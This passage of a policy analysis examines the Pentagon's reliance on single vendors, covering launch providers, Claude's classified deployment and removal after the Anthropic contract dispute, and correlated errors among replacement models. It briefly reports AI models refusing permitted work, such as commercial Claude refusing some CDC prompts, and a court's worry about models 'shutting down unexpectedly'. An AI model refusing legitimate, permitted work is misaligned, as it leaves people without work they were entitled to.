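The newcomers are further behind. Those that joined through on-ramps can compete only for less demanding missions, so they cannot launch missile-warning satellites in Vulcan's place. According to Quilty Space, a market research firm whose report Novelly describes, established rocket makers typically flew their new rockets two to four years late, and new providers averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Before the November failure, the firm forecast a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, with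 2028 the worst year. A newcomer making three launches a year from 2027 would add 12 by the end of 2030, so filling the gap would take about a dozen such companies, all starting in 2027. The shortage could be smaller than forecast if satellite makers also run late, as they often do, or if SpaceX's much larger Starship takes over a lot of the work.

SpaceX's plan to scale down the Falcon 9, the rocket the military now relies on most, and concentrate on Starship creates uncertainty. SpaceX appears to have designed Starship mainly to launch its own Starlink internet satellites, so the rocket may not suit other payloads at first. Starship would also need its own certification before it could carry the most valuable satellites. SpaceX is unlikely to retire the Falcon 9 abruptly, because its July order alone commits it to 18 Falcon 9 launches by the end of 2027, and it has years of other military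 launches to complete.

The Space Force says its mix of providers is sufficient. It told Axios that it uses several companies so that "no single vehicle transition impacts national security", and that it was confident they could launch its missions "in the coming months". Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees national security launches, promised to support ULA's investigation.

For the next few months the Space Force is probably right. The Falcon 9 flies often, GPS satellites have moved to it smoothly, and delays to less urgent satellites are tolerable. But the statement equates having several providers under contract with having several that can fly. The providers' transitions to new rockets also overlap. ULA has finished with its old rockets before its new one is dependable, Blue Origin's first orbital rocket is not certified, and SpaceX is also preparing to change rockets. A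 long Falcon 9 grounding early in 2027 would leave the Space Force with no certified rocket ready to launch its most important satellites.

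## Claude on classified networks and its removal, 2024 to 2026

Rocket failures left the Space Force with one company able to launch its most important satellites. In contrast, Claude, the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, was still working when the Pentagon decided to remove it because it could not agree with Anthropic on contract terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon set a six-month deadline for replacing Claude, and the replacement took about seven months.

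### How Claude reached secret networks

Anthropic got Claude onto secret networks in November 2024 by adding it to Palantir's platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud and already had approval for secret data. Toh and Mullins describe Anthropic's models as the first foundation models (general-purpose models that other software builds on) on classified military networks. The military began using Claude in connection with its operations that year, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

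Commercial versions of Claude sometimes refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic trained separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. The department began using them in March 2025, again through partners' platforms. That June it approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, seven months after Palantir began offering it at level 6. The higher level probably came first because Claude was a component of Palantir's environment there, while Anthropic needed approval for its own model at the lower levels.

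In July 2025 the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this history as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Claude sorted and analyzed intelligence inside Maven Smart System. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department's platforms also permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Maven has supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, according to Toh and Mullins, though that alone does not show that Claude helped choose the targets.

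Anthropic had little technical control over any of this. Safeguards in its commercial products can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores. Its usage policy for the military was a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce.

### The two limits

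In September 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had applied to the military's use of Claude from the beginning, and the department had not objected before.

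Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. That reason could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans, and this problem gets worse as models improve.

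The department responded that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Emil Michael also described a practical problem. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. An officer in the middle of an operation would hardly have time to wait for an answer.

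Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving operations. The two accounts may describe the same offer, which the company intended as flexibility but Michael understood as a veto. Amodei told the department that he knew of no operation the limits had obstructed, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond those limits. The department was therefore worried mainly about future uses.

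Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what is needed for national defense. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the Act would be used to secure a product that the risk designation would treat as too dangerous to use.

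Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced in a post that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months.

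The six-month requirement shows the same dependence that led the Air Force to give Boeing a launch during the company's 2003 suspension. The department had declared a supplier a threat to national security but still needed it until autumn.

### Designation under two laws

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws. Each has its own route through the courts, which is why Anthropic filed two lawsuits and received two different answers:

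| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense provision | A 2018 supply chain security act |
| Risk Congress defined | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
| Effect | Excludes a company from the department's national security systems | Excludes a company from the department's contracts and subcontracts for covered products |
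| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the department, 2–1 |

Before 2026 nobody had publicly used section 4713, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic knew of one public use of the wider 2018 act, against a Swiss firm with ties to Russia.

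Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also cited the company's statements to the press during the negotiations. Separately, an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might object to other missions. Amodei had since assured the department that Anthropic had no objection.

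The technical claims against Claude did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. The government offered no rebuttal and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was about trust.

The government could still argue that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment because of its training, without a backdoor or any action by Anthropic. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But other developers also train models to refuse some requests, so this risk is not specific to Anthropic and is a reason to test every model and keep a backup.

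### Two courts disagree

Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, that the company did not fit the 2010 definition, and that the department had not explained why milder measures would fail.

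On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here". The email weighed heavily against the department because Lin found it hard to reconcile with a memo, dated two days earlier, that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected that the ruling underrated the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. He accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

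The D.C. Circuit sided with the department. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case because it did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

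The case turned on whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile governments in mind. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the verbs and held that "manipulate" could simply mean to operate or control something skillfully. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

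Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act covered deceptive acts of subversion, and she pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. Her objection is persuasive, because the majority's definition could also cover OpenAI if the department chose to apply it. OpenAI operates the safety filters on its models, which gives it more practical means of interrupting the military's work than Anthropic had.

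The department could have taken milder steps, such as ending its own agreement with Anthropic, refusing new ones and negotiating with Palantir to drop Claude as a component. Even Lin agreed that it was free to choose another vendor. The designations were a faster way to reach every contractor at once, and they also publicly accused Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

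Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the September decision, and the court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the full court is willing to reverse such panels, but not how often it refuses to rehear their decisions. The government's appeal of Lin's March order has been on hold in another appeals court.

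### Seven months of migration

The lawsuits had little effect on the migration. Lin's March order explicitly left the department free to move to other AI companies, and the section 4713 ban stayed in force throughout. Winning both cases would clear Anthropic's name and let contractors use Claude again, but it would not require the Pentagon to do so.

The department's chief information officer set the schedule on March 5, ordering every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

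| 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| March 5 | The 180-day period begins |
| March 19 | Military users describe Claude as hard to replace |
| June | The department is testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems |
| By summer | Maven Smart System has moved to other models |
| September 1 | The 180 days run out |
| September 10 | Michael puts the migration at about 90 percent |
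| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Toh and Mullins cite the March Reuters report as evidence of how deeply the military had built Claude into its work. By April the search for alternatives had reached small companies. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that a Pentagon technologist told Reuters the dispute had exposed how heavily the department relied on one provider and had forced it to diversify. One startup, EdgeRunner AI, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and then signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive suspected a connection but could not prove one.

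In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing the larger companies' models on classified systems. It was then three months into a six-month schedule. In September, Vincent quoted Michael as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured, which could be systems, users or the volume of work. The remaining tenth of the systems might include the hardest ones to move.

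The department missed its deadline by up to five weeks because Claude was in several different systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report. Three weeks after that report, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the two articles they cite for this are from March, which makes them poor evidence about October. The migration was probably complete or nearly complete on the networks Michael was describing.

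It is less clear whether the whole department has stopped using Anthropic. In April Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a new model for finding and fixing software flaws. News reports cited in Lin's order named the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, among the first users. Administration officials also disagreed. In early September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

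### What the department had to redo

GPS satellites could change rockets quickly because engineers had prepared for both rockets in advance, but the Pentagon had not prepared in the same way to replace Claude.

Testing had to come first. Each time a new version of Claude was due for military use, the cloud providers and the department tested its security and then evaluated its answers. Evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its responses with those of baseline models and of people. Anthropic only answered the department's questions. A rival's model presumably needs at least as much testing, and the department had to repeat the work for each of the three candidates. Each model also needed security approval for the networks it would run on.

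The prompts and software built around the model came next. For example, an analyst might have written a prompt that tells Claude to list vehicle sightings in a fixed layout for another program to read. A different model may lay out the same facts differently, causing that program to misread them or stop. Somebody has to find each of these connections, and there may be no list of them.

Contractors faced the same task with less guidance. The department wanted the ban in all current and future contracts, but companies did not know what it covered. Trade associations told Lin's court that members had "workflows thrown into disarray" and might have to reengineer products to keep their military contracts. Companies were especially unsure about products containing work that Claude had helped to produce. They could switch off a model much more easily than they could identify the parts of their software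 it had helped to write.

No official figure for the cost of replacing Claude appears to be public. The Pentagon may not know the total, because the cost is spread across the department and its contractors, mostly as staff time. The Air Force, by contrast, could put a price on moving Boeing's launches to Lockheed.

### Maven and Palantir

Maven, the most important system using Claude, was among the first to move to another model despite its many users, because Palantir controls the software between those users and the model. Once Palantir had connected and tested a replacement, analysts could use it with the same maps, data and screens. According to Michael, the last 10 percent in September lay outside Palantir's systems, in places where other organizations had to do the work themselves.

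An integrator can therefore reduce dependence on a model's developer, because it does the work of switching in one place and has a commercial reason to support several models. But the military could not have made the change without Palantir's cooperation.

Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Claude. Toh and Mullins describe Maven as holding data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn that data into targeting recommendations. A new integrator would have to move or rebuild all of this and retrain the users. The same problem can arise with cloud providers. Toh and Mullins cite a Navy cloud system that would have to be rebuilt to leave Microsoft's Azure.

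The Claude dispute didn't test this dependence, because Palantir cooperated. If the Pentagon had disagreed with Palantir over terms of use, a list of eight alternative AI vendors would have been little help.

### Did users lose anything?

Michael's account of the change is cheerful. The transition had "been great", and Maven's users preferred ChatGPT.

Even if Michael reported their views accurately, the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. The department had little reason to approve a newer Claude model after the designation in March, so by summer Maven's users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with a Claude model several months old. AI improves so quickly that users would likely prefer the newer model whichever company made it. Michael also praised Grok's speed, but an analyst checking possible targets needs accuracy more than speed.

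The earlier praise for Claude is also weak evidence about the present. Anthropic's brief quotes department officials who called it "far and away the best" model, but Anthropic chose the quotation, and the officials spoke before the replacements arrived.

An anonymous US official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This looks like contrary evidence, but the official blamed the government's software more than its models. GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other programs to the models, build agents that carry out tasks, or use AI inside an email inbox. The portal is also for unclassified work, so the comparison is not evidence about Maven. It does suggest that, for some users, the software around the model matters more than the choice of vendor.

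The department could settle the question by giving Claude and its replacements the same realistic prompts and comparing their scores. It may already have done so, but no such comparison appears to be public.

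## Several AI vendors on Pentagon networks

When the Pentagon decided in February 2026 to remove Claude, it already had agreements with three other frontier model developers. Microsoft had also won approval to offer OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud at the highest classification level, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Claude was still the only frontier model in military use on classified networks, so an approval had little effect until someone connected the model to software that people used. During 2026 the department added vendors for unclassified and classified work.

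### The prototype agreements of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to help build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together the agreements are worth at most $800 million, a little less than SpaceX received for seven launches that April.

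When the office made a similar award to OpenAI in June, it committed $1,999,998 at signing, or 1 percent of the maximum, according to the contract notice on HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

OpenAI's agreement used other transaction authority, the same flexible route the Air Force used to fund three new rockets in 2018. The Air Force made the rocket companies compete again before it ordered any launches. Washington Technology expected something similar for AI, with the four companies competing for individual orders. Instead, the department seems to have enlarged each company's agreement separately. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, which the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Later versions of the agreements added products and services, but officials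 blacked out the descriptions. The prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy as well as supply models. They could receive briefings on military missions, plans for adopting AI and sets of test questions for military uses. In return they would brief officials on their models' performance, forecast the risks of future models and comment on the department's plans.

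Suppliers who advise a customer on strategy have a financial interest in what they recommend. The Pentagon ran into this problem in 2010, when it justified a large rocket purchase partly with a survey that ULA had written. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the risk forecasts because they let companies judge the dangers of their own products. Having four advisers helps a little, since each has a reason to point out its rivals' weaknesses, but none has a reason to suggest that the Pentagon buy less AI.

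### GenAI.mil

The department opened GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified AI work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the only model. Officials planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Two of the three arrived, on the same day:

| Model | Plan or agreement announced | Available on GenAI.mil |
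|---|---|---|
| Gemini | December 2025 | December 9, 2025 |
| Grok | December 2025 | August 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| Claude | December 2025 | Never, because of the dispute with Anthropic |

The department had wanted Grok by early 2026, and in June an OpenAI official still expected ChatGPT to be ready in early July. A former defense official told Tucker the preparation was "arduous". Engineers have to build a separate environment for the model, find the computers to run it, keep track of users' security conditions and assemble the data it will draw on. While DISA builds the environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get into it or the model could get out of it.

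Adding a vendor therefore took seven to eight months even for unclassified work. That time went into the kind of advance preparation that makes it possible to move a GPS satellite to a different rocket quickly. The department can now move unclassified work between three models without waiting for another security review.

GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for almost nine months. The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had almost 1.7 million by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. More than half of the department's roughly three million personnel had thus tried the portal before it offered anything but Gemini.

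### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, which The Intercept obtained, is dated February 27, 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It lets OpenAI place engineers in military commands to help staff set up and use its models. A section on "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The records released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that the companies' agreements differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements.

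*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes another document, which requires OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract but later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but its text is blacked out. The draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not show how OpenAI's military models differ from its commercial ones.

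The Department of War announced eight agreements on May 1 that allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies will contribute resources to install their products. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives no prices, planned shares or selection criteria. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the companies include a startup, Reflection, as well as giants such as Google and Microsoft.

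### Who chooses the model

On GenAI.mil, users choose which model to use. A defense official told Tucker that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and that the department wanted people to be able to use the model they preferred for each task. In Maven, Palantir connects the models, and the department decides which ones it may connect. Emil Michael's account of users comparing ChatGPT with Grok suggests that Maven analysts have also been able to try more than one.

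Letting users choose a model is convenient, but it may not make their answers more accurate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of questions from four standard tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The best model answered 92.3 percent correctly, and always asking the right model would have raised that to 96.7 percent. Chen then built four automatic methods for choosing a model from the wording of each question. The best method captured about 9 percent of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Another, which asked a language model to choose, sent every question to the same model.

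People who know their jobs may choose better than software that is given only the question. They may also have good reason to choose a model for its speed or for a feature the others lack. Still, Chen's experiment makes it doubtful that offering three models gives much more accuracy than offering only the best one.

The Space Force has told ULA to expect about 19 of the most demanding launches under its current contract. The agreements with AI vendors made public so far contain no comparable promise. OpenAI's first $2 million was committed, but that doesn't guarantee it any particular share of the work. The department's announcements give GenAI.mil's total number of users but don't break it down by model. If nearly everybody kept using Gemini, the department would still depend on one vendor despite having three on the portal.

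The department also has not announced a regular on-ramp like the one in Lane 1. DISA publishes the security requirements, but an AI company doesn't know when it will next have a chance to join or how well its model must perform. Reflection's inclusion shows that a newcomer can get in, but not what it had to demonstrate.

The test questions the department may share with the four prototype vendors could become the basis of a performance standard. But a company that trains its model on the questions will score well without necessarily doing the job better, and if several companies train on them, their models may learn the same mistakes.

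### Moving work between models

GenAI.mil users can switch models in seconds to ask a single question, but saved work is harder to move. ChatGPT users can create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and Grok has reusable "playbooks". When the Department of War announced Grok's arrival, it claimed to be "eliminating vendor lock" and praised the playbooks for capturing institutional knowledge. An office that keeps its procedures in Grok's playbooks will have to recreate them if it leaves Grok.

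By May 2026 users had also created hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War. Gemini was the only model there at the time, so users presumably built them all with Google's tools. An official complained to Vincent in September that the portal offered no way to build agents that carry out tasks, so many of the existing agents may be little more than saved instructions, which a user could copy into ChatGPT in a minute. An agent that relies on Gemini's own search or file-handling features would take longer to move.

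On classified networks, an integrator such as Palantir can switch models most easily if it treats the model as a replaceable part from the start. OpenAI's engineers may make switching harder. They will probably make the company's models more useful to the commands they join, but they have no reason to build software that works equally well with Gemini.

### Smaller vendors and open-weight models

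NVIDIA and Reflection both work on open-weight models, whose weights are published. If the Pentagon kept a copy of one on its own computers, the developer could not withdraw it or impose new conditions, and the model would stay available if the developer went bankrupt. This would protect against the kind of dispute that ended the use of Claude.

To get this protection, the government or a contractor has to supply the computers and staff to run the model. Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such as the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in Chen's experiments, and the Pentagon is unlikely to allow those on secret networks. An open-weight model also needs its own security review. Unless the department installs and tests one in advance, it will not have one ready when another vendor leaves.

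Smaller companies may find it easier to supply models for tasks that the largest models do badly. Tucker reported that OpenAI considers ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. A unit could run a smaller model on a computer it carries, and the model would keep working if the unit lost its connection or a distant cloud failed. Such a model would be a modest substitute for Claude in analyzing intelligence.

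### Shared clouds, chips and owners

Having two vendors protects against an outage only to the extent that they depend on different things. Their use of different clouds is fairly reassuring. OpenAI's models have been approved for use on Microsoft's Azure. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, which met the requirements for Secret data in 2025, and Claude ran on Amazon's. A failure at Microsoft would therefore not normally stop Gemini.

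However, everyone on GenAI.mil reaches the models through the same portal, so a fault in its login system could cut off all three at once. Maven has the same weakness. Toh and Mullins list models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies among its tools, but an analyst could not use any of them if Palantir's software failed.

The vendors also depend on some of the same chip suppliers. OpenAI and xAI have relied heavily on NVIDIA's processors, while Google designs its own for Gemini. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips for both NVIDIA and Google. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could prevent every vendor from adding capacity for some years, though computers already in American data centers would keep running. A serious security flaw in NVIDIA's software could have a quicker effect, since operators might have to take many systems offline to repair it, though Gemini is the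 least exposed to that risk.

SpaceX, a launch provider, now owns xAI, the developer of Grok. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) describes SpaceX as a company that "now includes xAI". The department signed its classified-network agreement with SpaceX rather than xAI. On GenAI.mil, the supplier is called Starshield AI, after SpaceX's brand for government customers.

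A dispute with SpaceX could therefore affect both markets. In the summer of 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, as Albon reported. If a president carried out such a threat now, the Pentagon would lose one of its three main AI models and the only company able to launch its most important satellites.

The link also limits what the Pentagon can do to SpaceX. The Pentagon banned Anthropic from its contracts, but it could hardly ban SpaceX over a disagreement about Grok. The Air Force's suspension of Boeing in 2003 had the same weakness. A buyer that wants independent vendors should therefore give Google and OpenAI more weight, though the link doesn't make Grok a worse model.

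### Different models, similar mistakes

Users will notice an outage but may not notice a wrong answer, and many will check for one by asking a second model. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* promotes the new arrangement as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". How useful those opinions are depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

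Shared errors are a problem when people treat agreement between two models as confirmation. They matter less when one model replaces another. If ChatGPT and Claude made exactly the same errors, replacing Claude with ChatGPT would leave an analyst no worse off, and the similarity would make the change easier.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how similar models' errors are by looking at questions that two models both got wrong. They counted how often the pair had chosen the same wrong answer:

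| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions matched, and compared a sample of those ratings with ratings by people. The models again tended to err in the same direction. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

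Random guessing is a weak baseline for this comparison because test writers include wrong answers that look right, and people often choose the same one independently. Agreement above the level of guessing therefore doesn't prove that the models have a common flaw. It is still a warning for anyone using one model to check another, because the checker will miss the errors that both models make, whatever the cause.

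Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

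independent votes. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. The formula gives about 1.7 votes for the three models on GenAI.mil if their errors are equally similar.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, and every judge was wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and its best member on 71.8 percent. The task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people also disagree about many of these sentences and a model could have a reasonable minority opinion. But item difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

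Newer models can still all fail on the same questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.3, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent), more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of those problems may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong. When Chen turned multiple-choice science questions into open-ended ones, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7 percent. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly. The open-ended test is closer to an intelligence analyst's work, where questions do not come with a list of answers.

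Results for computer code are mixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs by different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways, contrary to Kim and colleagues' result for multiple-choice questions.

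Some pairs of models seem to be nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Claude's deviations had a correlation of 0.12 with Gemini's, while those of a group of other frontier models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. One experiment is slim evidence about military work, but if the result held there, the Pentagon would have removed one of the two models best suited to checking each other.

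### One model checking another

Suppose an analyst gives two models the same 1,000 statements about enemy positions. All are false, and each model wrongly accepts 10 percent of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false statements that both will accept as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from what the models have in common, much as with two rockets that share an engine.

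If the errors are independent, both models accept 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the statements, which leaves 10 false statements unflagged. A correlation of 0.26 adds 0.26 × 0.09, or 2.3 percentage points, and raises the number to 33. The table compares several ways of checking the first model's work.

| Checker | Its error rate | Correlation | False statements that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
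| None | | | 100 |
| Model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| Model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Independent checker | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Independent checker | 10% | 0 | 10 |

The two correlations above zero come from experiments by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 open-weight models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity, and found a similar average correlation for the models' written answers. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. Two models from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for two models from the same family. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others.

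A second vendor's model is therefore worth consulting, since it catches about two-thirds of the first model's errors in this example. Better models would help more than additional vendors. If both models had a 5 percent error rate and the same correlation of 0.26, only 15 false statements would get past both instead of 33. A checker with a different source of information can also do better than a second model, even if it makes more mistakes. Someone with a fresh satellite image might misread it one time in five, but would not share an error that both models had learned from the same websites.

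Company names are a poor way to predict which models fail together, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues. The department could measure shared failures directly by giving the models on its networks several hundred past questions whose answers it has since established and counting how often all the models are wrong. It would need a large set, because with 17 shared failures in 330 problems, Chen could only place the true rate between 3 and 8 percent.

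## Approving a model that keeps changing

The developers of the models that replaced Claude release new versions every few months, and each time the department has to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. The Air Force took 23 months from its agreement with SpaceX to certify one version of the Falcon 9, and SpaceX flew that version for the last time eight months later.

The Department of War (2026) wants AI approvals to move much faster. Its AI strategy, a January 9 memo from Hegseth, orders the department's AI office to set up a schedule with vendors that allows new models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release". The schedule must make 30-day deployment possible, but not every new model has to be deployed in that time. The memo also makes this speed a primary criterion for buying models, so a slow vendor could lose business.

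The strategy treats testing mainly as a source of delay. It lists authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth justifies this by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

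### How far behind a slow review leaves a model

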